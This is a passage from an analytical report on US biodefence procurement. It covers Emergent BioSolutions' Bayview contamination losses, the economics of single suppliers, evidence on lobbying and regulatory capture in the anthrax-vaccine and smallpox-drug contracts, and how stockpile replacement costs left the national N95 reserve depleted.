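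Emergent's managers also had doubts. In June 2020 Sean Kirk, the executive in charge of manufacturing, wrote to a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement" and that senior executives had heard such warnings for years. A month later he assured AstraZeneca that Bayview had the right quality systems and a capable workforce.

Bacteria and other microbes spoiled several batches in late 2020. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found that one of its batches contained material from AstraZeneca's vaccine, and in April the government halted production. The losses, as the subcommittee's staff counted them, came to nearly 400 million doses:

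- about 240 million from production before the halt, which failed quality standards
- 60 million that expired in quarantine and were still awaiting destruction when the staff wrote
- about 90 million made after the plant reopened in the summer of 2021

Many of these doses were never finished, because the count includes batches that Emergent abandoned partway through. The FDA released 180 million doses from the plant, and another 135 million were awaiting final processing or tests in May 2022. By these figures, Emergent lost more than half of what it started to make.

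The most serious accusation, made in the staff report, is that Emergent hid evidence from FDA inspectors in February 2021. About an hour before the inspectors toured the plant, employees removed yellow tags that marked two containers of Johnson & Johnson vaccine as having a possible quality problem. They put tags back that evening. A consultant working for Emergent wrote a few days later that the purpose seemed to be "to avoid drawing attention" to the containers. The removal is well documented, but the motive is the consultant's inference. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the timing.

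HHS ended the contract in November 2021, after paying $330 million, and avoided paying the remaining $320 million. It could have terminated for default, as it did with VaxGen, but BARDA's director said it chose to end the contract by agreement to avoid a long and costly legal fight. HHS did not ask for its money back because some of the vaccine had been usable.

Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and they repeatedly blame the Trump administration for the award and credit the Biden administration with cancelling it, which is a reason for caution about how they divide responsibility between officials. The evidence about the plant is harder to dismiss, because much of it consists of Emergent's own emails, inspection records, and briefings that staff from both parties could attend. Peter Marks, the FDA official responsible for vaccines, also admitted that the agency had trusted Emergent's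 experience too much.

Emergent told the FDA in April 2021 that a sudden move to full-scale production of two different vaccines had strained a plant running at full capacity for the first time, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). The company promised better training and independent testing of new batches, and its chief executive apologised at a House hearing in May. The explanation is plausible, because a government adviser had warned in June 2020 that Bayview had done mainly research and development for more than eight years. But Emergent had signed a contract to keep the plant ready for this kind of work, and it knew the plant's weaknesses when it signed.

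### Is a sole supplier better than none?

Officials who pay a troubled supplier can argue that the alternative is to have no supplier. Williamson proposed a test that suits this argument. An existing arrangement counts as efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative that would still be better after the cost of switching. Showing that the current supplier falls short of an ideal one is not enough.

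BioPort's rescue in 1999 probably passes this test if the vaccination programme was worth continuing. Closing the plant would have left the Pentagon with a shrinking stock of vaccine and a wait of six to eight years for a new product. But the House staff thought the programme should be suspended, and without a vaccine supplier troops would still have had other protection, including masks and antibiotics.

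The argument is much weaker for the years before. After the Gulf War the Pentagon considered other production sites and rejected them. It also gave little priority to a newer kind of vaccine, partly because developing one would take so long. If it had started in 1993, it might have had a second product between 1999 and 2001. The House Committee on Government Reform noted that there was only one producer because the Pentagon, the largest customer, had chosen to deal with only one, so the Pentagon's case for a single source was circular. Alternatives take years to develop, so an agency that considers them only in a crisis is unlikely to find one ready.

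The comparison is harder to make at Bayview because the staff report doesn't examine which other plants could have taken the work in May 2020, when companies around the world were looking for capacity. If there were none, reserving Bayview may have been a reasonable gamble, but that wouldn't explain why HHS paid for readiness the plant didn't have.

A related defence, correct in principle, is that somebody has to pay for idle capacity, because a factory that must be free in an emergency can't fill its schedule with other customers. HHS paid Emergent about $27 million a month to reserve space, whether or not the company made anything. Emergent's chief financial officer told investors in July 2020 that the reservations involved minimal costs and helped to raise profit margins. But the fee also had to cover the business that Emergent gave up, so a high margin doesn't prove that the price was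 unreasonable.

The contract required Emergent to keep its plants ready, but the government kept paying the fee while inspectors reported that Bayview was not ready. After the contamination was discovered, HHS withheld $18.5 million of the monthly fee. It could have made a similar share depend on passing an inspection from the start, which would have given Emergent a strong reason to fix the plant before it was needed.

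### Second sources and the contracts of 2026

A second vaccine supplier costs money every year but helps only if the first one fails. Suppose keeping the second in business costs $30 million a year, and the first supplier's main plant has a one-in-ten chance each year of a long stoppage. The second supplier is worth the expense if avoiding a stoppage is worth more than $300 million. Officials can estimate the cost fairly well, but the benefit depends on the chance of an anthrax attack during the stoppage, which nobody knows. That makes the second supplier easy to cut.

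Williamson notes that a buyer can also redesign a product to rely less on specialised assets. The single-protein vaccine that VaxGen failed to complete offered a way to do this, because manufacturers would not have to handle live anthrax bacteria, so more of them might compete. When GAO reported in 2007, HHS was planning a second attempt. Meanwhile, CIDRAP News reported that Emergent had itself won federal money to develop a next-generation vaccine.

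The improved vaccine that eventually reached the stockpile was Emergent's CYFENDUS, which BARDA had supported under a contract signed in 2016. The FDA approved it in July 2023 for people who have been exposed to anthrax. It requires two doses, taken with antibiotics, which is an improvement on the long series of injections that soldiers receive with the older vaccine, BioThrax. But it did not give the government a second supplier. Emergent BioSolutions' *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing for investors, states that CYFENDUS has the same active ingredient as BioThrax, so a problem with that ingredient could stop both. The attached contract includes work to approve a backup company for filling the vials, but this protects only the last stage of production.

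Emergent now also owns the botulism antitoxin and the two antibody treatments for anthrax that HHS ordered in BioShield's early years, all of which it acquired from other companies. It owns a smallpox vaccine and a treatment for that vaccine's side effects as well. HHS started with several suppliers for these products, and takeovers reduced their number.

The government kept buying from Emergent after Bayview. In the third quarter of 2025, Emergent BioSolutions (2025) reported new orders of $56 million for the smallpox vaccine, $52 million for the treatment for its side effects and $30 million for CYFENDUS. *Emergent BioSolutions Gets $60m in Smallpox Contracts* (Baker, 2026) reported another order for the side-effect treatment, worth about $54 million. In August 2026 BARDA ordered another $24 million of CYFENDUS, in the 21st modification of the 2016 contract. The Department of War (the Pentagon)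 had earlier ordered up to $21.5 million of BioThrax for 2026, with options for 2027 and 2028.

The economist Ronald Coase doubted that hold-up was common, because companies that exploit a customer risk losing future business. That risk is a weak deterrent when the customer has no other supplier. Emergent lost a contract for factory space over problems at its Bayview plant, but HHS could not punish the company by buying anthrax vaccine from someone else.

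Emergent depends on the government too. In an August 2026 filing, Emergent BioSolutions (2026) listed the availability of US government funding first among its risks. The 2011 contract allowed for about $250 million of anthrax vaccine a year, whereas the two latest CYFENDUS orders total $54 million. Outsiders can't tell whether the price per dose has changed, because the unit prices are blacked out in the published 2026 contract.

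## How a supplier can shape what an agency buys

Emergent was the only licensed maker of anthrax vaccine, but this gave it power over the government only as long as the government wanted the vaccine. A company in that position therefore has a strong interest in what the stockpile is required to hold. Emergent paid dozens of lobbyists while HHS was deciding what to buy, and two other biodefence suppliers each had a director or chief executive who advised the government on biological threats. There is good evidence of these efforts, but much less evidence that they changed what HHS bought. The clearest sign of influence comes from the negotiations over a smallpox drug.

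### Why a small industry can get its way

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The article became the best-known statement of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

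Stigler's explanation starts with the effort it takes to follow a policy. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each. Few people would study the policy to save $25, let alone organise against it, but the oil companies had enough at stake to justify a large political effort. Elections don't correct this, because voters choose a representative and can't vote separately on oil quotas. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries gains little support from voters to offset the determined opposition of all ten. Industries can also offer political parties the votes and resources they need.

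Stigler estimated that the oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but cash would have drawn new refiners into the business to claim a share. Industries therefore tend to prefer favours that keep rivals out. A stockpile contract can also do this if only one company's product meets the requirement, because newcomers then can't share the money.

Stigler expected the smallest industries to have little political power unless they had some special advantage, such as being concentrated in one place. Anthrax vaccine fits this exception, because a single plant in Michigan made all of it. Government Executive's *Biodefense Showdown* (2006) reported that Representative Mike Rogers had contacted HHS six times about its purchases from BioPort, as Emergent was then called. His spokeswoman said he was not telling HHS to buy from his constituents and only objected to relying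 on a single source for any vaccine, though BioPort was itself the single source of anthrax vaccine after VaxGen's contract collapsed.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, states set looser weight limits for lorries where more farmers owned them and where they were less of a threat to railways, as the theory predicts. But when Stigler tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier, more than half of the results were not statistically significant. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

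According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman holds the more moderate view that rules that benefit the public can also protect established companies. For example, the FDA's requirement to prove that a drug works burdens small innovators more than large firms. The anthrax vaccine licence protected patients from a bad vaccine, but it also protected Emergent from competitors.

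Stigler advised researchers to infer a law's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss reject this method, citing the economist Roger Noll's point that every policy redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. A stockpile purchase, for example, always has a winner. Their test therefore also requires evidence that the industry deliberately caused a shift away from the public interest. They think the US airline regulator abolished after the 1970s probably comes closest to meeting this demanding standard, but even there they find proof of the industry's role elusive.

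### Channels of influence

A company can influence an agency through the legislature, which sets the agency's budget and can summon its officials. Roll Call's *Seeking a Shot in the Arm* (2004) reported that BioPort had employed an experienced vaccine lobbyist since 1998, formed a political action committee in 2002 to make campaign donations, and advertised in newspapers read by members of Congress. Lobbying can also work as a threat, because even officials who want to serve the public may avoid a decision if they expect a company's allies in Congress to punish them for it.

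Companies also hire former officials, who know how an agency makes decisions and whom to call. Serving officials may go easier on a company that might employ them later. Officials may also have earlier business ties to suppliers. In a 2020 complaint, Rick Bright, a former director of BARDA, alleged that Robert Kadlec, who ran HHS's preparedness arm, and other officials had steered contracts to friends and former business acquaintances. Roll Call's *Trump health official's approach to contracts faces scrutiny* (2020) found that Emergent had received more than $1.2 billion from Kadlec's division since 2017. The total doesn't prove the allegation, because Emergent had large government contracts before Kadlec took office.

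A supplier also controls information that the agency needs. Emergent's lobbyists told officials that the company might stop making anthrax vaccine if the government bought none for civilians. Only Emergent knew whether it would stop, and officials could not safely find out by refusing to buy.

A shared outlook is harder to trace. Biodefence is a small field in which the same people advise the government, work for companies and attend seminars together. They may sincerely agree about a threat because they mostly hear from one another, and a company can benefit from that agreement without having created it.

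### From threat assessment to purchase

A BioShield purchase begins when the Department of Homeland Security declares an agent a material threat and HHS sets a requirement, according to Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014). For the stockpile as a whole, the health secretary decides which threats to prepare for and what to store, on the advice of an interagency group called the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise. A company can press for something different at each decision.

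| Decision | What a company can press for |
|---|---|
| Is this agent a material threat? | A frightening scenario that existing products can't handle |
| What does the stockpile need, and how much? | A larger number of people to protect, or a specification that suits its own product |
| Which products should the government help to develop? | Early funding, which may improve the chance of a later sale |
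| Who gets the contract, and at what price? | Less competition, a higher price or an easier deadline |

GAO raised the concern about early funding. It advised HHS to give products the same consideration for the stockpile whether or not BARDA had paid for their development, according to HSToday, a homeland-security news site.

The best-documented case at the threat stage involves Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary who advised the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security on bioterrorism. From 2001 to 2012 he was also a director of Human Genome Sciences, which developed raxibacumab, one of the anthrax antibody treatments that Emergent now owns. *Anthrax drug brings $334 million to Pentagon advisor's biotech firm* (Willman, 2013) reported that he received more than $1 million from the company during those years. Over the same period, he warned officials that terrorists could easily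 make anthrax that resisted antibiotics. In a 2003 report for the Pentagon, he urged the government to give "great priority" to a new kind of drug against it.

That May, the company's chief executive had told a House committee that it needed a government commitment to buy raxibacumab. The homeland security secretary declared anthrax a material threat in 2004. HHS placed its first order for raxibacumab, worth $174 million, in June 2006. Also in 2006, Homeland Security issued a separate declaration for anthrax that resists several drugs. By August 2012, the government had bought $334 million worth of raxibacumab.

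Scientists doubted that resistant anthrax would be so easy to make. Paul Keim, an anthrax geneticist, told Willman that making such a strain was beyond even someone with graduate training, and that the changes would usually leave the germ unable to kill. None of the animal tests of raxibacumab used resistant anthrax. But the case for the drug did not rest entirely on resistant strains, because it could also help patients diagnosed too late for antibiotics alone.

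Danzig disclosed the directorship in a footnote to the 2003 report and said he had listed it on confidential government forms. Several officials who had taken his advice said they had not known about it. Danzig said he saw no conflict and had never lobbied for the purchase. Willman's account contains no evidence that the company told Danzig what to say. An adviser with a financial interest may influence a threat assessment as much as a lobbyist would. The conflict of interest deserved more open disclosure, but it doesn't prove capture on its own.

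### The campaign against VaxGen

Emergent's managers saw VaxGen's 2004 contract as a threat to the company's survival. They nearly tripled Emergent's lobbying budget that year, and by June 2007 they had paid 52 lobbyists a total of $5.29 million. The lobbyists included Jerome Hauer, who had been HHS's acting assistant secretary for emergency preparedness, and two former policy aides to Vice President Dick Cheney. The Los Angeles Times uncovered the lobbying figures, according to CIDRAP News' *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* (2007).

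They argued that civilians had no stockpile of anthrax vaccine, that Emergent could supply one at once, and that VaxGen had not proved it could deliver. VaxGen never delivered the vaccine. But according to the newspaper, Emergent and its allies in Congress also ridiculed VaxGen and attacked the competence or motives of officials who supported its vaccine.

The campaign may have deprived VaxGen of help when it most needed it, after the potency problem emerged in 2005. Noreen Hynes, who headed the HHS office in charge of BioShield products, told the newspaper she had asked for permission to advance VaxGen some money, but officials "at the highest level" had refused. The law would have allowed an advance of almost $88 million. In May 2005 HHS ordered its first doses from Emergent, 19 months before it cancelled VaxGen's contract.

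Philip Russell, a former senior biodefence official, said that politics had driven the cancellation and that VaxGen would probably have fixed the vaccine with a little more time. Russell was not neutral, because he had supported the vaccine while in government. HHS attributed the cancellation to VaxGen's poor performance.

The scientific record supports HHS's decision to cancel. The FDA stopped the human trial because the vaccine was unstable, a problem that lobbying did not cause. VaxGen's managers admitted that the vaccine lost potency but disputed how much this mattered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *VaxGen's anthrax vaccine hits snag*. Russell's "little more time" also looks optimistic, because the HHS official Craig Vanderwagen conceded in ProPublica's *Snafus Mar Vaccine Program* that five years was a more reasonable expectation for a new vaccine than three.

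The officials' refusal of the advance is more plausibly an effect of lobbying. But they had good reason to hesitate, because the company's product was losing strength, and the newspaper's account, as CIDRAP News relates it, does not establish why they refused.

### Half of the stockpile's budget

In March 2021, The New York Times published an investigation into Emergent's influence on the stockpile. It drew on more than 40,000 pages of documents and interviews with more than 60 people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*. The Times reported that Emergent had lobbied for purchases of its anthrax vaccine, which took a large share of an annual budget of about half a billion dollars and left less for pandemic supplies such as masks.

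Accounts of the investigation differ on the share. Becker's Hospital Review reported more than half, while Pharmaceutical Processing World reported almost half over ten years. The lower figure fits better with Emergent's 2011 contract, which allowed at most about $250 million a year.

Emergent called the article "misleading". The White House moved a meeting President Biden had planned to hold at Emergent's Baltimore plant, and announced an audit of the stockpile. It does not appear to have published the audit's results.

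A Congressional Research Service review (2023) also supports the view that the stockpile is devoted mainly to a few threats. It found that between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, HHS committed three-quarters of its countermeasure spending, excluding COVID-19 money, to anthrax and smallpox. That figure covers several companies' products, so it can't confirm Emergent's share.

However, Emergent did not decide by itself what HHS bought. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) found that HHS used a review process with experts from several agencies to guide its purchases from 2015 to 2019. The annual reviews had lapsed, so the later purchases presumably relied on old ones. The process then stopped altogether during a reorganisation. GAO also found that HHS's planning reports failed to meet most of the requirements that Congress enacted in 2019. Weak reviews let a supplier's arguments carry more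 weight, and they also make it harder to show afterwards that those arguments were decisive.

### The smallpox drug contract

SIGA Technologies, a New York company, developed an antiviral pill to treat smallpox. In May 2011 HHS agreed to pay $433 million for 1.7 million courses and the final stages of development, as it announced in *BARDA supports first Project BioShield contract for smallpox drug* (2011).

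The need for the drug was debatable. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, and the only known stocks of the virus are in American and Russian laboratories. The government already owned $1 billion worth of vaccine, which reliably prevents death if given within four days of exposure. Donald Henderson, who led the worldwide eradication campaign, questioned whether the country needed more. But the vaccine can't save people who are diagnosed too late, and Homeland Security had declared smallpox a material threat in 2004.

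The Los Angeles Times' *Cost, need questioned in $433-million smallpox drug deal* (2011) used internal emails and memos to reconstruct how SIGA won the contract. In October 2010 HHS chose SIGA for a contract reserved for small businesses. Chimerix, a rival, protested, and the Small Business Administration ruled SIGA was too large because of its ties to billionaire Ronald Perelman's holding company. HHS could have given the contract to Chimerix or reopened the competition to companies of any size. Instead it decided to negotiate only with SIGA, on the grounds that nobody else could supply a drug within five years. Brian Goodger, an HHS contracting officer, called this reasoning "a stretch" in an email.

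HHS's negotiators wanted to pay about $170 a course, based on SIGA's costs and the prices of similar drugs. SIGA replied that its costs were irrelevant and that the price should reflect the drug's value. One HHS official called SIGA's projected profit of 180 percent "outrageous". On April 6, 2011, SIGA's chief executive, Eric Rose, asked for a more senior negotiator. Two days later Nicole Lurie, who headed biodefence planning at HHS, wrote to promise one.

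The final contract works out at about $255 a course, 50 percent more than the negotiators had proposed. The contract also paid for development, so the real increase was somewhat smaller. The new lead negotiator, Goodger, had doubted the case for excluding SIGA's rivals, so it is not obvious that HHS picked someone who would favour the company.

SIGA also had political connections. It had paid lobbyists $800,000 since 2005, and Perelman and others at the holding company had given more than $600,000 to federal campaigns over two elections, about 65 percent of it to Democrats. Until January 2011, Rose sat on a board that advised Lurie. SIGA said it had lobbied only for biodefence spending in general. Lurie said that HHS had awarded the contract on merit and denied writing to Rose about it, but HHS later acknowledged the letter. Senator Claire McCaskill asked HHS's inspector general to review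 the contract, according to CIDRAP News' *NEWS SCAN* (2011).

Chimerix protested again, and in June 2011 HHS removed SIGA's exclusive right to fill later orders that could have raised the contract's value to $2.8 billion. A rival with a legal right to protest proved a better check on SIGA than HHS's own specialists. Emergent had no such rival after VaxGen failed.

The drug also did better than sceptics expected. In 2010 and 2011, officials at HHS and the FDA saw no clear route to approval, but the FDA eventually approved it for smallpox. Deswal (2024), in *SIGA scores HHS contract for smallpox vaccine Tpoxx worth $113m*, reported further orders of about $138 million in 2023 and $113 million in 2024. HHS has also given notice of another purchase from SIGA without competitive bidding.

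### Applying the test for capture

Carpenter and Moss's test depends on a standard for the public interest, and the stockpile law provides one. The version in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) directs HHS to consider whether it could address a threat in a way that makes better use of the stockpile's resources and increases preparedness as much as possible. Congress tightened these rules after most of the disputed purchases, but the standard is a reasonable way to judge those purchases.

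| Decision | Against the public interest? | Deliberate action by the company? | Did the action cause the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS cancels VaxGen's contract | Probably not, because the vaccine was unstable | Proven | Inferred, and the FDA's objections are a sufficient explanation |
| Anthrax vaccine takes about half of the stockpile's budget | Possible but unproven | Proven | Inferred |
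| HHS buys raxibacumab | Disputed | Proven that the company asked for a commitment, but not that it directed Danzig | Inferred |
| HHS negotiates only with SIGA | Disputed, because a rival was available | Not proven | Inferred |
| HHS pays SIGA more than its negotiators proposed | Probable | Proven | Proven for the change of negotiator, inferred for the price |

The price HHS paid SIGA comes closest to meeting the test. HHS's specialists had estimated a fair price, SIGA objected, and a senior official replaced the negotiator within days. But HHS might have raised its offer even with the original negotiator, because it had already decided to deal with only one company. This is weak capture at most, because the public still got a useful drug.

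Anthrax is a harder case because the government had its own reasons to worry. After the anthrax letters of 2001, officials thought an airborne attack could kill thousands in a city such as New York, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Vaccine Costs High, Yet Uncertainties Are Many*. The VaxGen contract is also good evidence that Emergent did not create the demand. HHS ordered 75 million doses from VaxGen, Emergent's rival, in 2004, and 78 million from Emergent between 2007 and 2011. Lobbying may have influenced who received the money, but HHS had wanted a similar number of doses from the start.

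A high threat ranking doesn't justify every purchase. By 2011 Homeland Security had declared 12 pathogens material threats, and the declarations alone can't justify spending half of the budget on one vaccine. An investigator would need to compare the lives that another $100 million of anthrax vaccine might save with the lives the same money might save if spent on other threats. The answer depends heavily on the chance of an attack, and some of the government's assessments are confidential.

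Emergent's spokeswoman said in 2007 that the company's lobbying had "ultimately served the national interest", because without it the government might have had no anthrax vaccine for civilians. This is a serious defence, because a purchase that serves the public is not capture even if lobbying secured it. The defence is strongest for the orders of 2005 and 2006, when VaxGen was late and no other licensed vaccine existed, and weaker for the following decade, when the government already had a stockpile and was deciding how much more to buy.

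## How a stockpile runs down

Most drugs and vaccines in the stockpile expire, including anthrax vaccine, so the government has to keep buying them just to hold the same number of doses. While the budget stayed roughly flat, replacing old products left little money for anything else, and officials had to choose what to go without. Their choices included going without a large reserve of respirator masks, and masks ran short in 2020.

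### The cost of standing still

Suppose a reserve holds *N* doses that cost *P* each and last *L* years. If managers spread their purchases evenly, a fraction 1/*L* of the doses expires each year, so keeping the reserve at the same size costs

*N* × *P* ÷ *L*

a year. For example, 25 million doses at $28, about the top price in Emergent's 2011 contract, cost $700 million to buy. The table shows what they would cost to maintain from an annual budget of $500 million, which is close to what Congress gave the stockpile in 2013.

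| | Doses last three years | Doses last four years |
|---|---|---|
| Doses to replace each year | 8.3 million | 6.25 million |
| Annual cost of replacement | $233 million | $175 million |
| Left for everything else | $267 million | $325 million |

According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), managers first set aside money for staff, utilities and security, then use the remainder to cover smallpox, botulism, nerve agents, radiation and influenza. Bad timing can make this harder. If all 25 million doses arrive in the same year, they also expire in the same year, and the $700 million bill to replace them is larger than the whole budget.

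The government can reduce the cost by paying a company to develop a longer-lasting version. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *The Nation's Medical Countermeasure Stockpile* (2016), the BARDA official Gary Disbrow said the case for extending a product's shelf life from three years to ten was very clear, but the case for going from five to six was weaker. By the formula, going from three years to ten saves the reserve in the example $163 million a year, while going from five to six saves only $23 million. If the new version costs $300 million to develop, then once the new doses have replaced the old ones, the longer extension pays for itself in about two years and the shorter one in about 13.

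According to the workshop's figures, the stockpile held more than $7 billion worth of products, and Congress had given it between $500 million and $625 million a year since 2004. Even if managers spent $600 million a year on replacement and nothing on staff or storage, the average product would have to last roughly 12 years. Anthrax vaccine expires sooner than that, though some equipment may last long enough.

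New BioShield products raise the stockpile's costs, because the stockpile has to pay to replace them. Greg Burel, then the stockpile's director, warned the workshop that BARDA's investment would be wasted unless someone kept replacing what it had bought. Stockpile officials later told GAO that for many years much of their funding had gone to maintaining existing supplies. In 2022 GAO found that the stockpile held most of the types of product that experts had recommended, but often in smaller quantities than they advised.

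### Expired vaccine and the military

GAO's 2007 audit of BioShield also found that three lots of the vaccine HHS had bought from Emergent as a stopgap had already expired. They contained about 520,000 doses worth more than $12 million. Another 28 lots, which had cost $123 million, would expire in 2008, and 25 more, which had cost $106 million, in 2009. GAO warned that HHS could lose over $100 million a year. The three sums come to about $241 million, roughly the price of all 10 million doses HHS had bought by 2006, so almost all of that first reserve would have expired by the end of 2009.

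The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which then ran the stockpile, normally threw expired lots away, but ASPR told it to keep these three for use in an emergency. FDA rules prohibit the use of expired vaccine, although the FDA can extend an expiry date in limited circumstances. GAO recommended destroying the lots, because ASPR could not guarantee their potency and using them might damage public confidence. ASPR had a reasonable motive, since an old dose might be better than none after a large attack, but that justified testing the doses and asking the FDA for an extension rather than planning to break its rules. HHS kept the vaccine, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

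GAO also proposed that HHS share its supply with the military, the only other large user of the vaccine. The military would take the oldest doses from the stockpile before they expired, and the manufacturer would refill it with fresh ones. If the military uses *M* doses a year and pays for them, the cost to HHS falls to

(*N* ÷ *L* − *M*) × *P*

In the example with four-year doses, if the military needs 2 million doses a year, the cost to HHS falls from $175 million to $119 million, but more than 4 million doses still expire unused each year. Rotation therefore can't prevent most of the waste when the reserve is much larger than its users need, and HHS later ordered far more vaccine.

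The Pentagon and HHS had discussed rotation in 2004 but saw obstacles. ASPR thought it would be hard to transfer money between the departments. The two also used different laws to protect the manufacturer from claims over the vaccine, and delivering doses to troops around the world would be difficult. GAO concluded that the legal problem could be overcome, and the Pentagon pointed out that it already bought smallpox vaccine from HHS.

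On March 11, 2008, the Pentagon and CDC signed an agreement for the stockpile to supply the military with anthrax vaccine. GAO closed this recommendation as implemented but did not record how many doses the military then took. The agreement doesn't seem to have resolved the issue, since eight years later Frank Gottron of the Congressional Research Service told the National Academies workshop that Congress was still interested in letting the military use anthrax vaccine that was about to expire.

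### The masks that were not replaced

An N95 respirator is a fitted mask that blocks most airborne particles. In 2006 Congress paid for 104 million of them for the stockpile, according to *Recommendations for the National Strategic Pandemic Stockpile* (Holdren, Cassel and colleagues, 2020). The stockpile sent out 85.1 million N95s during the 2009 influenza pandemic, its largest deployment up to then.

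The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* reported that officials had never restored the reserve. In March 2020 it held about 12 million usable N95s and another 5 million that had expired. The earlier figures imply that about 19 million were left after 2009, so any purchases over the next decade can't have replaced much of the loss. The usable N95s and 30 million surgical masks together came to about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks the country would need in a severe pandemic.

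The inspector general's office found that the stockpile distributed its supplies effectively. Between March 11 and March 24, 2020, it sent out 90 percent of its pandemic supplies in three shipments, which left it with almost nothing more to send.

Replacing the 85 million N95s would have given hospitals more time, though it would not have prevented the shortage, because 85 million was less than 3 percent of the estimated need of 3.5 billion. The government could probably have afforded to replace them. If a respirator costs $1 and lasts five years (both figures are assumptions), keeping 85 million in stock costs $17 million a year, plus storage. Keeping 3.5 billion would cost $700 million a year, more than the stockpile's whole budget at the time. A lack of money can therefore explain why the stockpile was never ready for a severe pandemic, but it explains less well why the stockpile had so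 many fewer masks than in 2009.

However, the inspector general's office found that funding had not kept up with the stockpile's duties, which had grown since 2002 to include pandemic influenza, hurricanes and Ebola. By its figures, the budget fell overall between 2010 and 2017. Emergency funds had paid for the masks that the stockpile released in 2009, so replacing them meant finding money in the regular budget.

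GAO found that in most years after 2009, Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the administration requested, so Congress was not the main obstacle to a larger budget. Stockpile officials told the inspector general's office that they could not ask for more within CDC's budget without cutting or ending other CDC programmes. This looks more like loss of priority than underfunding, although CDC may itself have been under pressure to keep its total request down.

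Officials also chose to prioritize products that the government could not get quickly in an emergency. Burel told a Senate committee in June 2020 that, without more funding, the interagency group advising the stockpile had recommended against buying products that were normally on sale, such as masks. This policy is sensible for an attack on one city, because suppliers elsewhere can help, but it fails in a pandemic, when every hospital wants masks at once. American hospitals kept few masks in stock to save money, and many of the masks came from abroad.

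Officials had some warning of this. Government reviews after the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak stressed the need for domestic manufacturers. In August 2019, Crimson Contagion, a federal simulation of an influenza pandemic, found that other countries would keep their supplies for their own citizens. ASPR issued its report on the exercise in January 2020, too late for agencies to act on it.

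The criteria experts used to rank products may have added to the problem. GAO describes five: how critical a product was, how many threats it could address, how well it worked, how easy and cheap it was to maintain, and how easy it was to use. A mask might do well on several of these, but none measured whether hospitals could still buy a product during an emergency.

The lack of a strong lobby for masks is a less certain cause. Mask makers also sold to hospitals, so none is likely to have depended on the stockpile as heavily as Emergent did. Several companies would also have shared any order, which gave each less reason to pay for a campaign. Still, their trade association called for "immediate action" to restock N95s in mid-2009, and an association of state health officials made a similar recommendation in 2010. The trade association's president later said that the government had never followed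 its advice, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked*.

A request from a trade association is much weaker than Emergent's campaign with 52 lobbyists, but no direct evidence shows that more lobbying would have changed the decision on masks. Official threat assessments, as well as lobbyists, supported buying anthrax vaccine, which took about half of the budget. The decision to rely on the commercial market explains the missing masks most directly, and the flat budget made that decision harder to avoid.

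### From CDC to ASPR

On October 1, 2018, HHS transferred the stockpile from CDC to ASPR. The stockpile no longer had to compete with CDC's other programmes, and its budget began to rise slightly. ASPR's budget request for 2019 would have allowed it to replace expiring products, but not to fill all the gaps it had identified.

The transfer went badly. ASPR told the inspector general's office that it had held planning meetings in March and August 2018 but could not produce notes from them. ASPR staff said they had never seen a plan for integrating the stockpile. Two years later, stockpile staff were still switching between CDC's and ASPR's computer systems. During the pandemic, they had to take time away from the response to explain to ASPR colleagues how they allocated supplies.

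The interagency group's annual reviews had also lapsed. The group did not meet from 2018 to 2020, and ASPR officials told GAO that nobody was responsible for completing the reviews. Stockpile staff relied instead on the 2016 review and on instructions from the head of ASPR.

These lapses made the stockpile harder to manage, but they probably don't explain the missing masks. The interagency group completed its reviews every year from 2006 to 2016, yet officials still did not rebuild the mask reserve.

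### Did neglect return after the pandemic?

The stockpile again has more to maintain than it can easily afford, although its budget has not gone back to its old level. In fiscal years 2020 and 2021, HHS committed $6.1 billion of COVID-19 relief money to supplies for the stockpile, mostly ventilators and protective equipment. Dawn O'Connell, then the head of ASPR, later told a Senate committee that the stockpile held 35 times as many N95s as when the pandemic began, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If it held 12 million at the start, it had about 420 million by then.

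HHS also created an office to strengthen domestic production of medical supplies and resumed the annual reviews. ASPR carried out the first two new reviews, in 2020 and 2021, with a shortened process. CDC officials told GAO that their experts had not helped develop these reviews and that CDC's chance to comment was a formality.

In 2023 the HHS Office of Inspector General made six recommendations, including that ASPR write a strategic plan for the stockpile and finish integrating it. By January 2025 the office had closed all six as implemented. One of them asked ASPR to "work to increase" the stockpile's annual funding, which ASPR could do without getting an increase.

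The regular budget has grown since the pandemic. It was $845 million in 2022, and ASPR (2026) lists $980 million for 2025 and $1 billion for 2026. For 2027 the president has requested no increase for the stockpile and a cut of about $355 million to ASPR's total budget. That request, set out by ASPR, would end a programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies and add about $325 million for a separate reserve of the active ingredients used to make medicines.

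The government's own estimates of what the stockpile needs are much higher than its budget. The Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025) compared the 2025 budget of $980 million with an official estimate of $1.588 billion. The Alliance is an industry group, and companies that sell to the stockpile would benefit from a larger budget, but the estimate came from the interagency group.

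The gap could widen as BARDA's work produces more products. In its latest multiyear budget, ASPR (2026) expects the stockpile to take over up to 13 of them by 2029. *ASPR's PHEMCE Multiyear Budget (MYB) for FY 2025-2029*, by the consultancy Everglade, reports that ASPR estimates taking over and replenishing them will cost roughly $854 million.

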